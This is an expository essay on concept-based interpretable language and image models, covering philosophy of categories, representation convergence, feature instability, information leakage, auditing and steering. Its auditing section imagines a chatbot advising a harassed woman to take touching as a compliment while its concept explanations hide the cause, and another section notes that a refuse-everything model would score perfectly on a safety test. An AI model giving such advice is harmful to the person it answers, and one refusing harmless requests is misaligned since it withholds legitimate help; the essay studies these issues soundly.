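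The theorem doesn't guarantee that such variables exist, and often they don't. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observations. Even when they do, the theorem doesn't cover some concepts. Two people could read everything a preacher has written, agree on what he will write next, and still disagree about whether he is an extremist, because neither is using "extremist" only to explain why one sermon resembles another.

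### Lilies, fish and emeralds

The philosopher John Dupré accepts that categories can be real but denies that there is one correct set. In his view, which he calls *promiscuous realism*, things resemble each other in many real ways, and people choose among these resemblances according to what they are doing.

One of Dupré's examples was the lily. When he wrote about it in 1981, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, though no cook would call garlic a lily. Botanists have since moved both plants to another family, but their classification still doesn't match everyone's needs. A cat owner, for instance, needs to group day lilies with true lilies because both can cause fatal kidney damage in cats, but day lilies aren't in the lily family. Peace lilies aren't in it either, and they usually only irritate a cat's mouth.

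"Fish" causes a similar problem. Trout and lungfish both have fins and live in water, so a river manager can sensibly count both as fish. But lungfish are more closely related to cows than to trout, so a biologist who wants every group to contain all the descendants of a common ancestor must either count cows as fish or stop using fish as a group. California's legal definition of fish includes invertebrates, so an appeal court ruled in 2022 that the state could protect bumblebees under its endangered species law. The river manager, the biologist and the judges could agree on every fact about trout, lungfish and bees, but a concept list with a single entry called "fish" would suit only one of them.

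Dupré thinks some groupings are better than others. Guide Labs dropped one cluster because its words had little in common except their spelling. That cluster is a bad topic, though it might be useful to someone building a spelling checker.

Nelson Goodman took a more radical position. In 1955 he invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. The date in its definition doesn't show that "grue" is more artificial than "green", because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman thought that people trust "green" because they have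 a long history of using it in predictions, and he later denied that there is a ready-made world for categories to match.

This is a strong argument against deriving categories from the data alone. It is weaker against natural abstraction, because learners may share a preference for the same simple regularities and all settle on green. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing AI models.

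### Do separately trained models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. One of their reasons is that the more tasks a model takes on, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. Another is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation.

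Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model found the ten others it represented most similarly, and a language model did the same for the captions. The score was the share of the ten captions that belonged to the ten pictures. Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, even when compared with vision models trained only on pictures.

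Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much similarity could arise by chance. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The uncorrected scores had unfairly favoured larger models, partly because those models have more layers and researchers report the best match between any two layers. For one measure that compares the overall layout of two models' representations, the correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the ten-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)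 points out that this contrast is a little hard to interpret because the measures also differ in what they compare.

The neighbours may have matched so well because there were few to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The overlap between the two models' nearest matches fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent. The overlap between two vision models, or two language models, stayed between 35 and 62 percent, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

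Vision and language models still agreed about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement when they compared the nearest 1 percent of a collection (about ten items out of 1,024) instead of the nearest ten items. This supports the realist up to a point, since some divisions seem hard for any capable learner to miss. But arguments about a concept list are often about much finer boundaries, such as whether "abuse" includes controlling behaviour.

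Language models agree with one another about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found that six of them ranked the similarity of captions within the same class of picture in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But all six had learned from text that people wrote. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate the compressed picture of the world that people use, rather than the world itself. If so, the models may agree because their human sources did. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar structures inside different models aren't enough to show that those structures represent reality.

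### Features that fail to recur

Even if other models have different concepts, a developer might try to find those of a single model. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's hidden states into features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn substantially different sets of features. If the features were the model's own concepts, both autoencoders should find the same ones.

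Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often the same features recur when training is repeated. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and changed only the random start. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of runs, but few features were close to the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

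Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to parts of words. Automatically written explanations contained the word "substring" for 39 percent of the unstable features, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

Even the unstable features together covered much the same region of the model's internal space in each run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided that region differently. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field accurately, one with grid lines running north and east and the other with lines running north-east and north-west, and their maps would have no squares in common. This fits Dupré's view quite well, because there is something real to describe and more than one way to divide it.

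The researchers' own choices also affect what an autoencoder finds. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the features an autoencoder learns change with how many it is allowed to learn. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, explain that many sets of concepts can account for the same hidden states. Researchers therefore need to add an assumption of their own to choose among them. They usually assume that only a few concepts are active at once, which may be a good assumption.

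### Neurons that people can read

Researchers have to add an autoencoder to a model, but *neurons* are already part of it. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers gave up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign is a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*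 (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested short written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features.

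A model can be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, and the largest about 286,000. The post doesn't test the 90 percent estimate, but 286,000 neuron descriptions are too many for a person to read to understand how a model processes one token.

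If the neuron results hold up, they will weaken the case based on unstable features, because neurons are the model's working parts and don't depend on an autoencoder's random start. Developers would also have a better reason to look at a model's own categories before writing a list. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as one concept. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends partly on this decision, and Tigges and colleagues make the same point. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron represents one concept if the concept is the name, but two if the concept is whatever the name refers to.

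How finely neurons divide a subject also depends on the network's size. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. The differences between cars are real, but the network's capacity helps determine which differences get a neuron.

### Concepts from people or from the model

*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that because recovered features are unstable, developers should build explicit concepts into language models instead of only searching for them after training. Under the heading "Whose concepts?", it then considers where the boundaries of those concepts should come from.

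Developers can impose concepts on a model, for example by using a human-written ontology. This may make the model easier to interpret, but it can limit what the model discovers, and fixing the concepts too early may erase distinctions the model would have learned. Alternatively, developers can let the model form its own categories. These may capture regularities that the human list misses, but they may also differ from how people organise the world. Shani doesn't think either approach is always better, and says the right balance depends on what the model is for. Steerling-8B, which has both known and discovered concepts, is one attempt at such a balance.

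This is much like Dupré's view applied to engineering, and it seems right but incomplete. Shani compares people with models but says little about which people. Particular people write an ontology, and the categories a model forms on its own also depend on people, since somebody chose its training text and somebody else may have to name what it learned.

### Where discovery could settle the matter

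Better evidence can in principle settle a dispute over a concept if the people involved would have nothing left to argue about once they agreed on every other fact.

Acceleration passes this test easily. Anyone who can measure velocity over time can calculate it, and people with different instruments will get the same answer. Bone spurs mostly pass too. A surgeon can open the joint and check for extra bone, so a radiologist's report of a spur can be proved wrong, and better scans would resolve many disagreements. Somebody still has to decide how large a bump must be to count. A doctor planning surgery might set a different minimum from a researcher looking for early arthritis, though both would agree that the extra bone is there.

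Extremism has no correct definition for researchers to discover. In 2011 the British government defined it as opposition to "fundamental British values", and in 2024 it adopted a definition based on promoting violence, hatred or intolerance for certain political ends. A group could meet one definition and not the other without changing anything it said or did. Researchers can find out which groups are planning attacks, but not how intolerant a peaceful group must be to count as extremist.

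"Family" is hard to define because there are too many real relationships to choose from. The US Census Bureau counts people as a family if they live together and are related by birth, marriage or adoption. This leaves out an unmarried couple without children, although a hospital might reasonably treat each as the other's family. A geneticist tracing an inherited disease would leave out an adopted son and include a cousin the son has never met. A developer couldn't work out which definition to use by learning more about these people.

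Disability raises both kinds of question. An audiologist can measure hearing loss in decibels, and another can repeat the test. But many deaf people who use sign language consider themselves a linguistic minority rather than disabled. Some of them also rely on disability law when an employer refuses to provide an interpreter. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the law uses the category to decide who is entitled to help, and they may accept it only for that purpose. A developer could define "hearing loss" from the measurements alone. To decide whether it belongs under "disability", the developer would have to know what the grouping was for, and deaf people might not agree on the answer.

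## What happens to whatever the list leaves out?

However a developer decides where "hearing loss" belongs, the finished list will have gaps, because nobody can name in advance everything that might matter. A list is *complete* for a task if someone who knew only the concepts could predict the outcome as well as someone who saw the whole input:

P(outcome | concepts) = P(outcome | input)

If a list falls short of this, either the model predicts less accurately or the missing information reaches the output some other way.

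### The cost of one missing concept

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss a follow-up appointment. Its model scores their notes on concepts such as "lives alone", but its list of concepts doesn't include whether a patient can get to the hospital. Among patients who have the same scores on every listed concept, half have no transport. Of those, 90 percent miss the appointment, compared with 20 percent of the half who have transport.

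A model that uses only the listed concepts has to make the same prediction for all of these patients. Since (90 + 20)/2 = 55 percent of them miss the appointment, it does best by predicting that everyone will, which is right 55 percent of the time. If the hospital adds "has transport" to the list, the model can predict a missed appointment for one half and attendance for the other, and be right (90 + 80)/2 = 85 percent of the time.

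The gap in the list hurts patients with transport more than those without it. The 55 percent rule is right about 90 percent of patients without transport but only 20 percent of those with it. If the hospital double-books every slot it expects to be empty, most patients with transport will arrive to find someone else booked into the same slot.

The notes may well mention that a patient has no car, in which case the model can detect this even though the list doesn't include transport. Suppose all these patients live alone. The model could give "lives alone" a score of 0.81 for patients without transport and 0.79 for patients with it. A reader would see a high score for every patient, but the part of the model that makes the prediction could use a cut-off of 0.80 and be right 85 percent of the time. The explanation would then attribute to living alone an effect caused by a lack of transport.

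### How information leaks into named concepts

When both parts of a model learn together, training rewards this kind of leakage because it improves the predictions. Training the concepts separately doesn't prevent it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to score pictures of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. None of the pictures showed a four or a five, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

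This worked because a score reflects how close a picture is to counting as a four. A nine probably looks more like a four than a zero does, so small differences between low scores are a clue to which digit the picture shows. Rounding every score to yes or no removes some of these clues. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry more information about the pictures than one might expect.

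An incomplete list makes leakage worse. In another experiment, a model had to predict whether at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true labels for the two concepts reached 0.875, the highest those labels allow. The model with two concept scores reached 0.999. Each score also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75, although neither was supposed to contain information about that number.

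More recent work measures leakage by comparing a concept's score with its true value. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that *task leakage* occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the outcome. I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the hospital example, every patient lives alone, so the true value of "lives alone" gives 0 bits of information about who will miss an appointment, while the leaky score gives about 0.4 bits.

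*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated task leakage for four designs, with one training run for each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

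Lists written by language models may be especially prone to leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept information so that it no longer matched the names. A model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should then have done no better than chance. The label-free design, which gets its list from a language model, leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

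Developers have a reason to tolerate some leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing a model to use only the bottleneck can make it substantially less accurate. Allowing leakage may be acceptable in a product that only has to be accurate, but it is a poor choice if people are supposed to rely on the explanations.

### Removing a concept doesn't remove the information

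Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested whether a bottleneck could stop a model from using gender to recognise what people in photographs are doing. The idea is reasonable, since a model limited to concepts such as "a stove" and "an oven" shouldn't be able to use the gender of the person frying. GPT-3 proposed the concepts for 200 activities, and 1,976 concepts remained after the first filters, most of them objects or places.

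The researchers measured *bias amplification*, which is roughly how much more a model's predictions reveal about gender than they would if the model were equally accurate but made its errors at random. An ordinary network scored 8.68 percent and the bottleneck model scored 8.19 percent, so replacing people's faces with a list of objects reduced bias amplification very little.

The model used 332 concepts to classify a photograph of frying. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the 307 smallest together contributed about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking". A person who read only the top concepts would have missed part of what decided the original answer.

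They then looked for the concepts most useful for guessing gender. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but the list also included "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". They removed the 46 concepts that a language model had rated as most biased and retrained the model, but it became no fairer. They attribute this to the new model leaking gender through the remaining concepts. Blanking out the biased concepts in the old model, without retraining it, reduced bias amplification by only 0.3 percentage points.

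Two other changes worked better. The researchers let each image use only its strongest concepts, and they trained the model against a second model that predicted gender from its answers. Together these changes brought bias amplification down to 6.29 percent, with accuracy 1.4 percentage points below the ordinary network's. But the second model has to be trained on gender labels, so a developer who leaves gender out of the data, perhaps hoping to be fair, can't train one.

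### Where Steerling-8B puts the rest

Steerling-8B has a separate category, discovered concepts, for what its list omits. Guide Labs chose to allow three discovered concepts for every known concept, for a total of 101,196, after finding that five brought no measurable improvement.

Guide Labs found that the model had learned, without being told to, separate concepts that weren't on the list for British spelling, typing errors, garbled characters, and numbers written as words. Atlas tagged text using forms that covered matters such as topic and tone, so it isn't surprising that the model had to discover spelling itself. Although these concepts look harmless, British spelling is a clue to where a writer comes from, so the model might respond to nationality even if a developer deliberately left it off the list.

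Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. This works well for British spelling, because the tokens are British spellings. It would probably work less well for a pattern with no characteristic words, such as a habit of doubting what women say. On Guide Labs' measure of coherence, known concepts mostly scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlapped a lot.

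Adding an unlabelled concept to a model doesn't guarantee that it will capture the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their three-number model, it didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the two that already had names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes two safeguards against this. One penalizes overlap between known and discovered concepts. It detects only linear relationships, which Guide Labs argues is enough because the output is a linear sum. The other replaces the model's scores for known concepts with the correct labels during part of training, so that the scores have less chance to pick up anything extra. Guide Labs phased this out towards the end of training, since no labels are available when somebody uses the model. None of its four interpretability metrics directly tests whether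 a known concept's score contains information beyond what its name describes.

The residual channel takes the rest. Guide Labs calculates the concepts' share of each output score as

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

where the vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored.

| | Known and discovered concepts | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from smaller models | 91.9% | 8.1% |
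| After the main stage of training | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After the final stage | 87.6% | 12.4% |

Guide Labs considers the forecast close, though the residual was about one and a half times as large as predicted. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the concepts' share rises as developers use more computing power, so the residual may be smaller in a bigger model. The results from smaller models don't show whether the residual would disappear.

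The table doesn't separate known concepts from discovered ones, but Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so an outsider could calculate the split.

Ignoring minus signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. With the minus sign ignored, as in the formula, these total 10 points, and concepts account for 9 of them. But the final score is 2, and the residual supplied half of it.

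Guide Labs originally planned to do without a residual. In Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the output depends only on the two sets of concepts. In later trials with a smaller model, the version without a residual did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. It got about 31 percent right, compared with 36 percent for the version with a residual and 25 percent for guessing.

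By contrast, Guide Labs found that removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training made little difference on several benchmarks. Both results can be right, because Steerling-8B was trained with parts of its residual missing. But benchmark averages are a poor measure of performance on rare subjects, which a list is most likely to omit.

### Experiences without a name

Some things are missing from a list because the people who know about them have no word for them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who worked in an office at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A professor kept touching her and once kissed her against her will. She developed symptoms of stress, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her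 reason for leaving was personal. Officials rejected her claim. In 1975, Wood and other women with similar experiences looked for a name for what had happened to them and settled on "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*. It happens when people can't make sense of an important experience, or can't explain it to others, because their group has had too little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses. The professor lacked the concept too, but he didn't need it. Fricker contrasts this injustice with having a disease that doctors haven't yet identified, which can be just as isolating but may be only bad luck.

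Other philosophers, including Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus, have pointed out that marginalised groups often have their own ways of describing what happens to them, but more powerful people either don't learn these descriptions or refuse to use them. For a concept list, the two problems need different remedies. Developers can find a word a group already uses by reading what its members write or by asking them, but they can't extract a word that nobody has yet.

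Suppose Guide Labs had run Atlas on text from 1974. The tagger might have labelled an account like Wood's "office romance" or "resignation". A model trained on the resulting list might still have formed a discovered concept for such accounts, if the text contained enough of them. But whoever named it would have seen words like "boss", "desk" and "alone", and might reasonably have called it "Office Life". When the new term appeared a year later, Guide Labs would have had to relabel the text and retrain the model to add it as a known concept.

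### Concepts that only the machine has

A model may also have learned something that no human has named. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people still don't understand.

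Some researchers propose inventing new words for concepts the list leaves out. In their trial, they added each new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer, so people could use the word in a prompt and see what the model produced.

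Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would make researchers more careful. OpenAI once found a "sentiment neuron" that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human idea, while a new name would make them more likely to check. This is a good reason not to attach familiar labels to discovered concepts too quickly, but a list full of invented words would be much harder for most people to read.

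One objection to coining new words is that people can describe any concept with the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". That makes new words convenient rather than necessary, a weaker claim than their title suggests. They also acknowledge that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

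The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human play. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles.

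The grandmasters learned from positions on a board, without needing names for the concepts. But according to Hewitt and colleagues, all four had won world championship titles, so they were unusually well prepared to learn. Four people are also too few to show how often such teaching would work. Chess players can also judge an idea by whether it helps them win. If a bank's model had an unnamed concept that made it refuse loans, a loan officer could learn to recognise the pattern without knowing whether it was insight or prejudice.

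### What an auditor sees

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes investigating a harmful output by looking up the concepts that contributed most to it and then finding similar passages in the training data. Suppose a chatbot whose concept list has no entry for sexual harassment tells a woman whose manager keeps touching her to take it as a compliment. An auditor might find that the answer drew on "Workplace Relationships", "Giving Advice" and "Second-Person Address". All three are plausible, and together with the other contributions and the residual they add up exactly to the output score, so nothing appears to be missing.

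A search of the list for "harassment" would find nothing, and a monthly report that counted harmful concepts would record no cases. Readers of the report could easily conclude that the chatbot never gives such advice.

An unusually large residual might alert the auditor, but the residual can stay small if the missing information has leaked into "Workplace Relationships". The model will then look well explained even though the list still has a gap. The residual is also harder to investigate than the "other" category on a form, because someone can read the forms.

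Guide Labs' demonstration with the computer scientist raises a similar problem. Guide Labs says that turning down the concept "Person-Role Nouns" worked, but the name describes a type of word, not a bias. An auditor who hadn't already noticed the bias in the answer would have had little reason to suspect that concept.

Researchers can look for gaps without relying on the list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy using exact scores with its accuracy using yes-or-no values. If the exact scores work much better, the list may be missing something or may be wrong for the task. *AnyBottle*'s comparison with an opaque teacher model can also reveal gaps. Both methods find gaps that affect accuracy, but a harm may not affect it. If the training text is full of people telling women to take such behaviour as a compliment, a model that repeats the advice is predicting the text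 well.

Searching the training data may help more here, because Guide Labs' tool finds similar passages without using concept names. The auditor might find that the answer closely resembles posts from an old forum, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that similarity doesn't prove the posts caused it. Even then, somebody has to recognise the advice as harmful before they can search for its source. Tong and colleagues could measure gender bias only because others had already recorded whether each photograph showed a man or a woman.

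## Does choosing the concepts control the model?

An auditor who recognised the chatbot's advice about harassment as harmful would next want to stop it. Turning down the concepts behind the answer might work, but only if those concepts drive what the model writes. Their names must also be accurate, or turning one down could change something else. Otherwise, a committee could agree on a definition of harassment without changing the model's advice.

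### Stopping harmful answers

Guide Labs tried two ways of using concepts to stop Steerling-8B from giving harmful answers. *Suppression* turns down the concepts that were active in a harmful answer. *Response steering* copies the pattern of concept scores from a better answer, such as "I cannot help with that", and applies it to the harmful request. The test prompts, from the safety dataset WildGuard, covered weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Suppression and response steering reduced the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer from 80 percent to 29 percent.

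This is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining, though 29 percent is still a lot of harmful answers. Guide Labs reports that the method also beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was LLaMA-8B, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B would have been a fairer comparison. Results for a simple instruction to refuse dangerous requests would also have been useful.

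The post gives one combined figure for suppression and response steering, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from copied refusals. It also doesn't report how often the steered model refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test.

Response steering also works without anyone reading the concepts' names. Copying the refusal pattern would work just as well if someone shuffled all 33,000 labels, because the concept scores would stay the same. Suppression doesn't require the names either if the developer picks whichever concepts were most active. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concept scores can control the output, but weaker evidence that a person can control it by choosing concepts by name.

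### Steering by name

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tests more directly whether a concept's name matches its effect on the model. Guide Labs picked 72 concepts at random and tried to make the model write about each one. It steered the model by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden state in several layers. For comparison, it put the concept's label and description in the prompt. A language model scored each result from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 on how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

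| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the final stage of training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it produced worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered them. The team's explanation is that training had never included this kind of intervention.

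In the final stage, Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to injected concept embeddings, rewarding it for raising the injected concept's score and for producing the concept's characteristic words. In a controlled trial, this raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, so the main benefit was more readable text. The finished model's combined score was still slightly below the score from prompting the earlier version. On this evidence, prompting for a concept may work as well as injecting it.

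To turn a concept down, Guide Labs pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the output scores of tokens that the concept's embedding favours. For a concept about publishing, these tokens include "ISBN" and "Penguin". Lowering token scores should work well for suppressing instructions that need particular words, such as the names of chemicals. It may work less well for suppressing advice to take harassment as a compliment, which someone can give in ordinary language.

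### Concepts that cannot apply

The best evidence against control comes from image classifiers, because researchers can change the list of concepts and see whether anything else changes. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined concept lists that language models had written for the 200 bird species. Even after filtering, the lists included "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, as well as "a Mohs hardness of 10" (the hardness of diamond) and "a trackpad or mouse". A classifier that uses these concepts gives every bird a score for each one. The score for a rasping voice might help identify a crow, if pictures of crows resemble text about harsh cries, but the explanation would still be false.

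A sensible list of concepts doesn't prevent this problem. Debole and colleagues gave several models the same expert-written concepts and varied how the models learned them. In the table, the first model learned from human labels, and the label-free model learned from CLIP's scores. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Model | Accuracy of answers (F1) | Accuracy of concepts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
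| Bird species | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Bird species | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gender of a celebrity | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Gender of a celebrity | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The label-free model identified birds almost as well as the other model but was much worse at recognising their features. Someone who checked only its answers would have had no reason to doubt its explanations. But machine labelling can work better. Another model learned the bird concepts from a system whose labels agreed closely with the human ones, and it scored 0.79 for concept accuracy.

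### Why random words can work

Two papers from 2023 went further and replaced meaningful descriptions with random ones. *Waffling around for Performance* started from a method that helps CLIP recognise things by adding machine-written descriptions to their names, such as "strong winds" for a tornado. Random descriptions worked about as well. But CLIP was still given the name "tornado", so the result mainly shows that the descriptions added little.

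The result in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) is harder to explain away, because its classifier identified birds from the descriptions alone. With 512 descriptions, the classifier was as accurate using phrases of one to five random English words as it was using attributes written by GPT-3, but with 64 it did much worse using the random phrases.

Random phrases can work because CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and a concept score measures how similar the two lists are. Each score therefore contains some information about the picture, even if the phrase is meaningless. Suppose CLIP turns a picture into just two numbers, a and b. One random phrase produces the score 2a + b, and another produces a − b. If the scores are 7 and 2, then a must be 3 and b must be 1. The classifier can get all the information in the picture's list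 from these two scores, and almost any other two phrases would work as well.

A real picture is represented by several hundred numbers, so a few hundred random phrases can capture most of the information in it. Using only 64 phrases loses much of that information, so it matters more whether the phrases describe features that distinguish birds. A long list can therefore give the people who chose it less control than a short one, even though it looks more thorough.

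Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the underlying flaw the *linearity problem*. Many recent models calculate their answers as

ŷ = W_f(W_c z) = Wz

where z is the list of numbers for the picture, W_c is a table of weights that turns it into concept scores, and W_f is another table that turns those scores into an answer. Multiplying by one table and then the other is the same as multiplying by a single table, W. If there are enough concepts, training can reach much the same W whatever they are called. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85 percent accuracy on pictures from 100 classes using random strings such as "yeoxs", and also using words from Wikipedia's coverage of Roman law.

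### Testing whether a list fits

Tapli and colleagues propose a test that developers can run before training. A model that compares pictures with text scores each picture against every concept. The test takes the 100 highest scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and calculates their *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of concept i. The entropy ranges from 0, when one concept has the whole share, to about 4.61, when all 100 have equal shares. A list fits well if a few concepts stand out for each picture, which gives a low entropy. Each number in brackets is how many concepts with equal shares would give the same entropy.

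| Pictures | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 3.08 (22) | 4.51 (90) | 4.57 (96) |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 3.66 (39) | 4.50 (90) | 4.57 (96) |
| Birds | 4.31 (74) | 4.49 (89) | 4.55 (95) |

The test separates sensible lists from nonsense, but the gap is small for birds, even though people wrote the bird concepts. Many birds share features such as black wings, which is probably why few attributes stand out in any one picture and the gap is small. A mediocre result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a list is bad. A list could also fit the pictures closely and still draw unfair boundaries, for example by defining abuse too narrowly. Tapli and colleagues warn that there is no universal pass mark, because the results depend on the model that does the scoring.

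They fix the linearity problem by adding a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so the two tables no longer combine into one. With this change, the list of concepts did affect accuracy. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings reduced it by about 25 percentage points on the ImageNet pictures. But these models get more than 80 percent of the pictures right with relevant concepts, so they probably still got more than half right with random strings, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

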